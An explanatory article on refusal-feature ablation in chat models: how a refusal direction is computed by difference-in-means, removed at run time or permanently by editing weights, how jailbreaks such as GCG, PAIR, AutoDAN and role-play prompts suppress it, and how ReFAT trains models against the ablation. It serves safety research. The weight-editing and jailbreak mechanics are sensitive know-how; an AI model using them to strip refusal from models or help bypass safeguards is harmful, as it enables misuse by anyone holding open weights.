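# Refusal-feature ablation as a simulated attack in safety training

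## How chat models represent refusal and how it can be removed

Refusal-feature ablation removes a signal from a language model's internal activations that the model largely relies on to refuse harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used it to disable refusal in open-weight chat models, whose parameters anyone can download. Later that year, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, used it for defence. They remove the signal while training the model to refuse, so that the finished model no longer depends on it.

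Developers teach chat models to refuse by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on chosen examples or on human preferences. Attackers then find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway. Adversarial training counters jailbreaks by exposing the model to attacks during training, but searching for strong attacks can take thousands of runs of the model for a single prompt. Ablating the refusal feature simulates an attack without this search, using only two averages and a subtraction. It is an open question how well this simulation substitutes for real attacks.

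### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A chat model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Nearly all current chat models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the token's vector and leave the old content in place:

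x̃ = x + Attn(x), then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus everything the layers so far have added. The stream does no computing itself. Layers pass information to each other only through it, and whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

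This additive structure explains why a single direction can matter so much. If some layers encode the harmfulness of a request along one direction of the stream, every later layer can use that information, and erasing the direction cuts them all off from it at once.

An activation is the value of the residual stream at one token and one layer. The activations most informative about refusal are at the last few tokens of the prompt, where the attention blocks have had access to the whole request and the reply has not yet begun. These tokens are the end of a fixed template that chat software wraps around each user message, and they mark the start of the model's turn.

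### Computing the refusal direction

The calculation starts with a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. The researcher runs the model on both, records the activation at the same layer and token position each time, and averages within each set. If μ is the harmful mean and ν the harmless mean, the refusal direction is

r = μ − ν

and r̂ denotes the same vector scaled to length one. The refusal feature of an activation x is its component along that direction, (r̂·x)r̂. Averaging washes out the topic and wording of individual prompts, and the subtraction cancels what the two sets have in common, such as English grammar or the chat template.

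This method, difference-in-means, is simpler than training a classifier, but it has a theoretical justification. The labels "harmful" and "harmless" may only approximate the concept the model represents. Suppose the model computes that concept with an unknown linear rule. Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, an AI research group, proved in a 2023 post that if this rule predicts the labels better than a constant guess, a step along the difference of means always moves the rule's output the right way. No other direction has a better worst-case guarantee for a step of the same length.

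Arditi and colleagues applied the method to 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to get one candidate direction for each layer and each closing token of the template. They then picked one direction per model, looking for one that caused refusal when added and, when removed, suppressed refusal with very little change in behaviour on harmless prompts.

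They then tested the chosen direction by removing it and by adding it. On 100 harmful requests, the unmodified models refused almost every time. Removing the direction at every layer and token made them refuse less often and give more unsafe answers. On 100 ordinary instructions, the models normally complied, but they began to refuse when the direction was added to the residual stream at a single layer. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that such information could be dangerous. General damage to the model could explain why removal stopped refusals, but it would not explain why adding the direction made a model refuse a question about yoga.

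The finding has held on newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) repeats the method on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and both interventions work as expected. It groups prompts by whether the model refused them, whereas Arditi and colleagues grouped them by whether the request was harmful. The two groupings overlap heavily but are not the same. Arditi and colleagues leave open what their direction means, since it could represent "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal. They also describe their work as an existence proof, not a study of the best way to find the direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) finds distinct directions for different categories of refusal.

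### Three ways to remove it

Papers use "removing the refusal direction" for three different operations. A toy model with a two-dimensional residual stream shows how they differ. Suppose the mean activation is μ = (4, 1) on harmful prompts and ν = (1, 1) on harmless ones. The refusal direction is then r = μ − ν = (3, 0), with unit vector r̂ = (1, 0), so the first coordinate represents the refusal feature and the second represents everything else. Suppose also that one harmful prompt has activation x = (5, 2).

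Projecting the direction out sets the first coordinate to zero and gives (0, 2). Resetting the first coordinate to its harmless mean gives (1, 2). Subtracting the mean difference takes away (3, 0) whatever the starting point, and here gives (2, 2).

| Operation | Formula | Harmful prompt (5, 2) | Average harmful prompt (4, 1) | Average harmless prompt (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project out | x − (r̂·x)r̂ | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
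| Reset to harmless mean | x − (r̂·x)r̂ + (r̂·ν)r̂ | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Subtract mean difference | x − r | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (−2, 1) |

Resetting and subtracting give the same result for the average harmful prompt but differ on individual prompts. Resetting gives every prompt the same refusal feature, while subtraction shifts every prompt by the same amount, so an unusually blatant request, like the one at 5, stays above the harmless mean. Subtraction also pushes a harmless prompt far below the harmless mean, to −2, which is a reason to apply it only to harmful prompts. Arditi and colleagues project the feature out. Yu and colleagues reset it when they attack a model and subtract when they train one.

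Projection has a hidden assumption, which is that zero means "no refusal". In the toy model it does not: harmless prompts sit at 1, and a value of 0 is one that neither group typically produces. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, make this point in general form. A linear function of the activation has no constant term, so it must be zero at the origin. An affine function has a constant term and can place its zero anywhere. They argue that nothing makes the origin a natural default, since typical activations often lie far from it, and they measure the refusal feature from the harmless mean. Their edit is

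x′ = x − (r̂·x)r̂ + (r̂·ν)r̂ + αr

Setting α = 0 gives the reset in the table. Setting α = 1 makes the refusal feature equal to the harmful mean, which moves the example prompt to (4, 2).

Omitting the constant offset can break the model. When Marshall and colleagues used plain projection on RWKV, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, it produced strings of meaningless characters. With the offset restored, the same model wrote coherent text and complied. On Llama-3 8B, the offset version also controlled refusal more reliably than simply adding r, although the cleanest switch between refusing and complying came at about α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, somewhat outside the range set by the two means.

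In small early experiments on a transformer, Yu and colleagues found that setting activations to zero along the refusal direction noticeably degraded performance. They also found that harmless prompts in Llama-3 8B lie well away from zero along this direction. Harmless prompts lie much closer to zero in Gemma 2B, which Arditi and colleagues had used, and Yu and colleagues suggest that this is why the earlier work reported no such damage. This explanation is probably incomplete, because Arditi and colleagues also projected the direction out of Llama-3 8B, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only 0.8 points. They used one direction for all layers, while Yu and colleagues computed a separate one for each layer, which may account for some of the difference.

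### Making the removal permanent

So far the removal happens while the model runs, and it ends when the intervention stops. Arditi and colleagues showed that a change to the weights has exactly the same effect as projection. The reason lies in the additive structure of the residual stream. Everything in the stream got there because some weight matrix W wrote it, by adding a product Wt to what was there before. Projection is a linear operation, so projecting the direction out of a sum gives the same result as projecting it out of each term. If earlier contributions already contain nothing along r̂, only the new term needs cleaning, and the cleaning can go into the matrix itself:

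W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

Once every matrix that writes to the stream has this form, no layer can write along r̂, so nothing needs to be removed at run time. *FATCAT*, a paper on hardware attacks (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), notes that this permanent edit is called abliteration. The edit requires no retraining and no examples of harmful answers. The edited model is an ordinary file that anyone can copy and run, which is why some defences simulate this edit specifically.

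Arditi and colleagues tested the edit on 159 requests from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for comparing attacks. Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2% of them after the edit, up from 7.0% before. The edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to only 22.6% with its default system prompt, a standing instruction to avoid harmful content, but to 79.9% without it. The higher figure is the relevant one for a defender, because anyone who holds the weights can leave the system prompt out.

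The edit does little harm to a model's general performance. Across the 13 models, most scores on general tests changed by about a point or less, though there were a few exceptions, such as Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on school mathematics. Only TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell for every model, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Some of its questions touch on conspiracy theories and stereotypes, and a model without its refusal training may well answer these differently.

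### Adversarial training as a minimum inside a maximum

Adversarial training asks for a model that behaves well under the worst attack available against it. Yu and colleagues write this for refusal as follows. Let x be a harmful prompt, y_r a refusal and y_c a compliant answer. Let H_x be the activations that the prompt produces, θ the model's parameters, and δ a perturbation from a permitted set T(x), for instance all vectors up to a certain length. The score z measures how strongly the model prefers refusing to complying:

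z = log p(y_r) − log p(y_c)

Training then aims at

max over θ of the average over (x, y_r, y_c) of [ min over δ in T(x) of z(H_x + δ, y_r, y_c) ]

The inner minimum is the attacker's move, the perturbation that does most to make compliance likely. The outer maximum is the developer's reply, a change of parameters that raises the score even then. (The printed equation in the paper divides one logarithm by the other, which would make the score rise as refusal became less likely. The paper's description in words, a log likelihood ratio, matches the difference given here.)

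Ordinary refusal training omits the minimum and sets δ to zero. Input-space adversarial training searches for changes to the prompt's tokens or to their embeddings, the vectors fed into the first layer. Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for perturbations of the internal activations, usually by following gradients for several steps. Ablation-based methods replace the search with a single perturbation determined in advance by the refusal direction.

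Substituting ablation for the worst permitted attack carries a known risk of making the model look more robust than it is. The worst attack gives the lowest score of any permitted perturbation, so the score under ablation can only be equal or higher. Training against ablation protects against other attacks only to the extent that they work in a similar way, or that the model learns something more general than how to respond to ablation.

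### The attacks and how researchers score them

Tests of these defences repeatedly use five families of attack. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes a compliant reply likely when added after a harmful request. Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, based on the target's replies. AutoDAN evolves whole jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most successful ones. Hand-written templates wrap the request in fixed text, often a role-play, that people have found to work. Prefilling fixes the first words of the model's reply so that it seems to have already agreed. This exploits a pattern that Yu and colleagues observed in Llama-3 8B, where a friendly, compliant opening tends to lead into a harmful answer.

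These attacks need different kinds of access. PAIR and the templates require only sending prompts, while prefilling requires control over the start of the reply. Ablation and abliteration need the model's weights, and GCG needs the weights of that model or a similar one. A defence can therefore be useful for a model available only through a company's interface but fail for one that anyone can download.

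The usual measure is the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests for which an attacked model gives an answer judged harmful. Mazeika and colleagues define it for N attack prompts x₁ … x_N that aim at a behaviour y:

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

Here f_T(x_i) is the model's reply, cut off after T tokens, and c is a judge that returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Both T and c can affect the success rate considerably. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing T alone could change the rate by up to 30% under the phrase-matching judges of earlier work, and they fixed T at 512 tokens.

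The simplest test searches each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts any reply without them as a success. It can therefore count harmless replies as successes and miss harmful ones. When Arditi and colleagues asked an edited Llama-3 70B for proof that the Earth is flat, it explained that the Earth is round, without using a refusal phrase. An edited Qwen 72B opened with a refusal but then outlined the forbidden plan. Because of these errors, they added another score from a model trained to detect unsafe content.

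In October 2026, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues showed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that judges can disagree widely about whether an attack succeeded. They ran eight attacks on three models with 50 requests each. One attack translates the request into a language with little training data. Its success rate was 96.0% when judged by phrase matching and 2.7% when judged by a language model that followed a scoring rubric. Part of the gap came from replies that only translated the request back into English. No single judge was always the strictest. For an attack based on nested fiction, a trained classifier found no successes, while the rubric judge gave a success rate of 37.3%.

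The number of attempts also matters, because many studies count an attack as successful on a request if any attempt works. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt. Over 90 attempts, it succeeds at least once about 60% of the time, even though the attack itself is no better.

Some judges come close to human opinion. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them on 400 replies that people had labelled. HarmBench's trained classifier agreed with the human labels 88.3% of the time. StrongReject, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, reached 89.5%, and JADES, which splits the request into sub-questions and scores each, reached 92.3%. The judges differed more on a harder set of 330 replies without any open refusals, where more than a third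 of the successes that JailbreakBench's judge reported were false alarms. Yu and colleagues average the verdicts of three judges, including HarmBench's classifier and a version of StrongReject. Averaging reduces the effect of any one judge's errors, but their percentages are then not directly comparable with rates from studies that use a single judge.

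## Do jailbreak prompts work by suppressing the refusal direction?

Ablation simulates real attacks well only if it affects a model in roughly the same way they do. Someone who can only type prompts cannot edit the residual stream directly, so a jailbreak would have to lower the refusal feature through its wording alone. Yu and colleagues argue that jailbreaks do this, even ones as different as GCG suffixes and role-play templates. They also argue that ablation is close to the worst perturbation an attacker could choose. There is fairly good evidence that many jailbreaks lower the refusal feature, although researchers have since disputed this for some attacks. The evidence that ablation is near the worst case is weak.

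### The shift that attacks cause

Yu and colleagues took 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and ran four attacks on them: GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a fixed set of hand-written templates. The targets were Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. For each attack they kept only the prompts that HarmBench's classifier counted as successful. They then averaged the last-token activations h at each layer over the modified prompts A(x) and over the original requests x, and subtracted:

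s = mean of h(A(x)) − mean of h(x)

The vector s is the average shift that the attack causes. If attacks suppress the refusal feature, s should point away from the refusal direction r. Yu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between s and −r, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They computed r from 500 harmful and 500 harmless instructions. As a baseline, they replaced r with the difference between the means of two random halves of the pooled instructions.

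All four attacks scored well above the baseline in all three models, except in the earliest layers. In two-dimensional plots, the activations of the attacked prompts move towards those of the harmless instructions over the upper layers.

The match is far from exact, though. The cosine similarity stays at about 0.5 or below in Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, and goes higher in Gemma 7B. A cosine of 0.5 means that only a quarter of the shift's squared length lies along the refusal direction. That is still a lot in 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. The other three quarters may be irrelevant to refusal, since a suffix adds odd tokens and a template adds a whole story. They may also contain a second way of getting the model to comply, and cosine similarity can't distinguish between these possibilities. Yu and colleagues kept only successful jailbreaks,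 so their comparison also doesn't show whether failed ones cause a smaller shift.

Two later papers found the same pattern. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, measured how closely activations align with the refusal direction under six attacks. Every attack lowered the average alignment, by up to 83%. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which introduced the DeepRefusal defence, reports a marked decline in alignment at the last token of the prompt.

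Both papers use the cosine between the whole activation and the refusal direction, which can fall because the refusal feature shrinks or because the rest of the activation grows while the feature stays the same. Percentage falls are also measured relative to zero, and the harmless average may not be zero. In the two-dimensional toy model, the average harmful prompt has a refusal feature of 4 and the average harmless one has 1, so a fall of 75% makes them equal. A fall of 83% therefore does not mean that an attack has moved a prompt 83% of the way to looking harmless.

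### Restoring the refusal feature

Yu and colleagues tested whether the shift along the refusal direction causes jailbreaks to succeed or only accompanies their success. They reran the successful jailbreak prompts with the refusal feature reset to its average value on the original requests, before any attack was applied. This undid the shift but left the attack's other changes to the activation in place, so a jailbreak that worked in some other way should still have succeeded. Instead, success rates fell sharply for all four attacks in all three models, and Yu and colleagues describe the attacks as effectively disabled.

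One objection is that raising the refusal feature might block any request, regardless of how the jailbreak worked. Adding the refusal direction can make a model refuse even a question about yoga.

The edit does not seem to cause blanket refusal. Yu and colleagues tested whether it damages the model in general, using benchmarks that include MT-Bench, which grades written answers to open-ended questions. A model that refused everything would have done terribly on MT-Bench, but Llama-3 8B only fell from 7.24 to 7.07 and Mistral 7B from 7.02 to 6.97, while Gemma 7B rose from 6.60 to 6.74. MMLU scores fell by at most 0.8 points.

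This is a little surprising, because Arditi and colleagues got refusals on harmless instructions by adding the direction at a single layer. The strength of the edit may explain some of the gap. Marshall and colleagues needed to go about 1.5 times as far as the harmful mean to get the cleanest refusals, while Yu and colleagues stopped at the mean. A more direct control would be to restore the feature on harmless requests wrapped in the same jailbreak templates. If the model still answered them, that would largely resolve the objection. Yu and colleagues don't report this control, but the restoration test is still their best evidence.

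### Is ablation close to the worst case?

Adversarial training calls for the worst permitted perturbation, and Yu and colleagues tried to show that the refusal direction nearly supplies it. They took each HarmBench request that a model refused when asked directly and ran the model on it 100 times. Each time they added a different vector of length one to the residual stream across all layers. Ninety-nine of these vectors were random, and the last was the refusal direction from one particular layer. They then ranked the vectors by the safety score z, the model's preference for refusing over complying:

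opt = average over x of [ 1 + number of random δ with z(H_x + δ) ≥ z(H_x + r̂) ]

A value of 100 means that the refusal direction left a score at or below that of every random vector.

The equations need two corrections before this result supports the claim. One, already noted, is that z must be the difference between the two logarithms, not the printed quotient. If the logarithms for refusing and complying are −10 and −40 before an attack and −40 and −10 after it, the model has become less safe. The difference correctly falls from 30 to −30, but the quotient rises from 0.25 to 4.

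The sign of the step is also wrong. The refusal direction points from harmless to harmful, so adding r̂, as the printed formula does, should make the model refuse more. These two errors cancel in the ranking. Adding r̂ lowers the quotient, so the direction would still rank near 100, but because it is the best of the 100 vectors at causing refusal. Correcting only one of the errors would put it near 1. The claim holds only if z is the difference and the formula subtracts r̂, which is probably what Yu and colleagues intended, since they describe the step as an attack.

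Even with both corrections, the result is limited. Only the directions from the last few layers rank near the top, but the training method built on this finding also subtracts middle-layer directions. And a short calculation shows that the comparison with 99 random vectors is a very easy test to pass.

For a small step, the change in z is roughly the dot product of the step with the gradient of z. Among steps of length one, the step directly opposite the gradient lowers z the most. Any other step lowers z by a fraction of that amount equal to its cosine with the steepest step. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosines for random steps have a standard deviation of 1/64. The largest of 99 such cosines is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, or roughly 0.04. The refusal direction could therefore lower z more than any of 99 random steps while lowering it only about 5% as much as the steepest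 step.

The test shows that the late-layer directions matter for refusal, but Arditi and colleagues had already shown this more directly with their ablation experiments. A real test of the worst case would compare ablation with a perturbation of the same size found by gradient search, as in LAT, but Yu and colleagues did not include one in the ranking.

### Directions found by gradient search

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) come closest to the missing comparison in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They find a refusal direction by using gradient descent to adjust a random vector until it meets three requirements. Removing it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it on harmless requests should leave the output nearly unchanged.

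Wollschläger and colleagues compared the directions they found by gradient-based search with the difference in means on models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama-3 families. The two methods disabled refusal about equally well when the direction was projected out, but the gradient-based direction did better on average when it was subtracted. The difference in means is therefore a strong single direction for projection, but apparently not the best one for subtraction, which Yu and colleagues use in training. The result may not carry over completely, since Wollschläger and colleagues subtract at one layer and Yu and colleagues at many. The search also has less freedom than an attacker who tailors a perturbation to each prompt, because it looks for one direction that works on all prompts and spares harmless ones.

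Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They define a concept cone by a set of perpendicular unit vectors b₁ … b_N and all their combinations with non-negative weights:

{ λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ_i ≥ 0 and at least one above zero }

In two dimensions, the cone is the quarter-plane between two perpendicular arrows. The weights cannot be negative because reversing one of the arrows would work against refusal. The researchers tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and ablating each one separately. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, however, the weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and did so faster in the smaller models.

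The directions in a cone could still all control the same mechanism. The cone's basis vectors are perpendicular, but removing one direction early in the network can change what later layers write along another. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this effect and therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer.

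They found several directions that approximately meet this condition and still control refusal, though each new one was less effective than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together steadily raised the attack success rate. With four or more, the rate was higher than from ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

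To test whether prompts can affect these directions, Wollschläger and colleagues gave GCG the extra objective of finding a suffix that suppresses the first independent direction. The suffixes clearly weakened that direction and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating it directly. Prompts can therefore weaken the direction, but the suffixes may not have worked through it alone, because the search also rewarded an agreeable opening and may have weakened the usual refusal direction too.

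It is still unclear how distinct the mechanisms are. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised every direction towards the same target replies, and produced the harmful replies by ablating the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that sharing targets may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Many directions, one control knob?

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found that different sorts of prompts give different refusal directions. They computed 11 directions from prompts that a model should decline or tends to decline. Some prompts concerned crime or hate speech. Others were too vague to answer, required abilities the model lacks, or were harmless but sounded dangerous. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

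Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had nearly the same effect. On Gemma 2 9B, each one raised refusals to 92–100% on prompts the model should decline and to 93–100% on harmless ones. The directions mostly changed the style of the refusal. One produced remarks about not being human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others produced moral or legal warnings. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control knob. The main reply to the claim that refusal has many directions is therefore that they control a simple behaviour, even though their geometry may be complicated.

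They explain the similarity using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each direction is a different mixture of the same core refusal features, plus features specific to a topic or style.

The reply has some merit, but these figures come from steering strengths at which the model refuses almost everything, which makes differences between directions hard to see. Even so, on Qwen 7B, the direction from incomplete prompts raised refusals to only 50%, while the other ten reached at least 93%. More importantly, adding a direction and removing one test different things. Many different directions may be enough to make a model refuse when added. A defence trained with ablation depends on what happens when a direction is removed, and the effects of removal varied greatly between directions. The table gives the percentage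 of previously refused prompts that each model stopped refusing after Joad and colleagues ablated a direction.

| Prompts used to compute the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety prompts (WildGuardMix) | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Safety prompts (CoCoNot) | 59.5% | 32.0% | 0.4% |
| Harmless but dangerous-sounding (XSTest) | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

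The mixed direction worked broadly, but most of the others transferred poorly. The low figures for general safety prompts are hard to reconcile with the paper's text, which reports that ablating the safety direction made safety refusals collapse but left 30% to 50% of refusals in the non-safety categories.

Part of the explanation may be that a difference in means averages out the topic only if the prompts have different topics. A direction computed from 32 hate-speech requests will partly represent hate speech as well as refusal, which would make it less similar to other directions and less effective on other requests. For a defence, the mix of prompts used to compute the direction can therefore matter as much as the number of directions in the model.

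Coalson and Hong add that the extra directions do not seem to work as backups. In the four models they tested, ablating the difference in means was enough to raise attack success sharply, even if other refusal directions existed. They call such refusal mechanisms fail-open, meaning that a partial failure leads to compliance. Refusal may depend on several directions at once, so that losing any one of them can disable it. This would reconcile the findings of Arditi and colleagues with those of Wollschläger and colleagues.

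### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Yu and colleagues treat the refusal feature as a measure of how harmful a request looks to the model. In their account, a jailbreak succeeds by making the request look less harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that harmfulness and refusal are two signals, found at different tokens.

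Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the chat template. They focused on cases where the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Activations at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the template grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. The difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the instruction therefore gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama-2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1.

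Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the two, the researchers followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the normal answer of "No" to "Certainly", as if the model now classified the request as dangerous. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

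A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a post presenting the work on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that answering "No" to this question is not a refusal, because a model that refused would decline to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by producing refusal words that fit the context. The main contrast still holds, but it is less clear what the refusal direction represents.

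Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was generally low for jailbreak prompts, while the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them. This supports the claim that jailbreaks suppress refusal, but counts against the broader claim that the model no longer represents the request as harmful.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that attacks on Llama-3.1 8B differ in whether they suppress the refusal direction. They examined successful prompts from three attacks in a late layer, where the refusal and harmfulness directions are nearly perpendicular. DAN, a role-play attack, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal active. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, suppressed both. PAIR suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active, which conflicts with Yu and colleagues' finding that PAIR lowers the refusal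 feature.

The two groups' results might conflict because they measured at different token positions. Chua and colleagues take the harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and the refusal direction from the template tokens after it. Yu and colleagues say they measured at the last token of the user's turn, which could mean either position. If Yu and colleagues measured at the end of the instruction, their refusal feature is closer to what Chua and colleagues call harmfulness, and both groups found that PAIR lowers it. The models and prompts also differ, so this explanation is only a possibility. The distinction probably matters less in the middle layers, where Chua and colleagues found the two directions closely aligned.

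Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, argue that each jailbreak needs its own explanation. Their method, LOCA, pairs a successful jailbreak with the original request that the model refused. It then changes the jailbreak's features to match those of the original request, one feature at one token per step, each time choosing the change it estimates will do most to restore the refusal. On Llama-3.1 8B, an average of six to eight changes in early layers restored it. They counted a refusal as restored if the first word of the reply matched that of the original refusal, which is a rough test.

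One jailbreak that Kumar and Ahuja studied came from AutoDAN, an attack that Yu and colleagues had also studied. The prompt told the model that it was in a "Developer Mode" and asked how to get illegal firearms. Kumar and Ahuja restored the refusal by strengthening a middle-layer feature that responds to harmful requests and weakening another that responds to harmless requests for code. They infer that the jailbreak both hid the harm and made the request look like ordinary programming. Ablating the refusal direction imitates at most the first effect. Their interpretation depends on the labels given to the features, however. In an earlier layer, the last change needed to restore the refusal strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, which they could not explain.

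### What training against one direction can rely on

Many jailbreaks at least partly suppress the refusal feature, and training with the feature removed simulates this. For the four attacks in the restoration test, the suppression seems to have been essential to their success. This is a reasonable basis for a defence that needs little compute, even if refusal depends on more than one direction. If losing one direction is enough to disable refusal, it makes sense to train the model to refuse without it.

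How well this training works against a jailbreak should depend on which signals the jailbreak leaves intact. A model that has to refuse without its usual refusal feature needs some other sign that the request is harmful, and the harmfulness signal is an obvious candidate. Using that signal would help more against an attack like DAN, which suppresses refusal but leaves the harmfulness signal intact, than against CodeAttack, which suppresses both before the reply begins. Against CodeAttack, the model may have to notice the harm in its own answer. Chua and colleagues found that a harmfulness signal appears while the model is writing such answers, though it is weaker for CodeAttack.

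The evidence that jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction also comes mostly from models that had not been trained with refusal-feature ablation. GCG and PAIR adapt their prompts to the target model, so once refusal no longer depends on the original direction, they may stop suppressing it and find another way to get an answer. The worst-case claim cannot rule this out, because a ranking against random vectors gives almost no information about what a targeted search would find.

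Another gap is that ablating the difference in means leaves representationally independent refusal directions almost untouched. A model could therefore pass the training by relying more heavily on one of those, which an attacker could then suppress. DeepRefusal was later tested against directions from concept cones for this reason. Coalson and Hong change the training itself by finding a refusal direction with gradient search, training the model to refuse without it, finding the direction it now uses, and training again with both removed. After several rounds, attack success rates on five models were 90.3% to 97.3% lower than for the undefended versions.

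## ReFAT: training a model to refuse while the refusal direction is removed

Yu and colleagues used the link between jailbreaks and the refusal direction to design a training method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT). They posted it in September 2024 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Like ordinary refusal training, ReFAT fine-tunes a chat model to refuse harmful requests, but it removes the refusal feature from the model's activations about half the time. The three models they trained this way became far more resistant to the ablation attack. They also became more resistant to GCG and PAIR, although the training included no jailbreak prompts.

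### The training objective

ReFAT needs two sets of examples. The first pairs harmful requests x with refusals y_r, and the second pairs harmless requests x with helpful answers y. Each set has its own loss, a number that training tries to make small:

L_refuse = −average over (x, y_r) of [ p · log P(y_r | H_x − R) + (1 − p) · log P(y_r | H_x) ]

L_utility = −average over (x, y) of log P(y | H_x)

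L = L_refuse + L_utility

H_x again stands for the activations the prompt produces. R is the set of refusal directions, one for each layer, and p is the probability of ablation. Both terms in the brackets reward the model for refusing, the first with the refusal feature removed and the second with it in place. The utility loss keeps the model from learning to refuse everything. Setting p to zero turns off the ablation, which leaves ordinary refusal training.

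This difference matters for a model that already refuses well. Suppose, for illustration, that such a model gives a refusal a probability of 0.9 normally and 0.01 under ablation. Without ablation, the refusal loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.1, which leaves little to improve. With p = 0.5, the average loss is about 2.4, and nearly all of it comes from the ablated half. Most of the training signal therefore comes from a case that ordinary refusal training never covers.

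ReFAT uses the fixed perturbation −R in the general adversarial training objective. It also drops the compliant answer y_c from the safety score and only raises the probability of refusing, so a developer doesn't need harmful answers to train on. Two of the methods that Yu and colleagues compared with ReFAT also lower the probability of harmful answers, and for these they had to use answers written by an uncensored model.

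### One training step

A step of ReFAT works as follows:

1. Take a batch of harmful requests with refusals and a batch of harmless requests with answers.
2. On every fourth step, recompute the refusal directions. Run the current model on 32 harmful and 32 harmless training prompts and take the difference in means at each layer.
3. With probability 0.5, remove the refusal feature from the activations of every harmful request in the batch, in roughly the last three quarters of the layers. Leave the harmless requests alone.
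4. Compute both losses, add them and update the weights.

The directions need recomputing because each update changes how the model represents prompts, so a direction from the start of training would gradually stop matching the signal the model uses. Each estimate is fairly rough. Yu and colleagues used 500 prompts of each kind to study jailbreaks, and sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so using 32 gives about four times as much error.

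After training, the model runs without ablation. Only its weights have changed, so it needs no more compute to run than before.

The pseudocode takes the means over the current training batch, while the text describes a separate random sample of 32 prompts of each kind. The batch size for Gemma 7B was 8, so the text must be more accurate for that model at least.

### Subtraction or projection?

The central step is ambiguous. Both the formula and the pseudocode subtract the mean difference, but the text describes removing the refusal direction, which would normally mean projecting it out. In the conference version, Yu and colleagues add that training omits the last term of their attack formula, which adds back the harmless average. Without that term, the formula is plain projection, so this remark also fits the projection reading.

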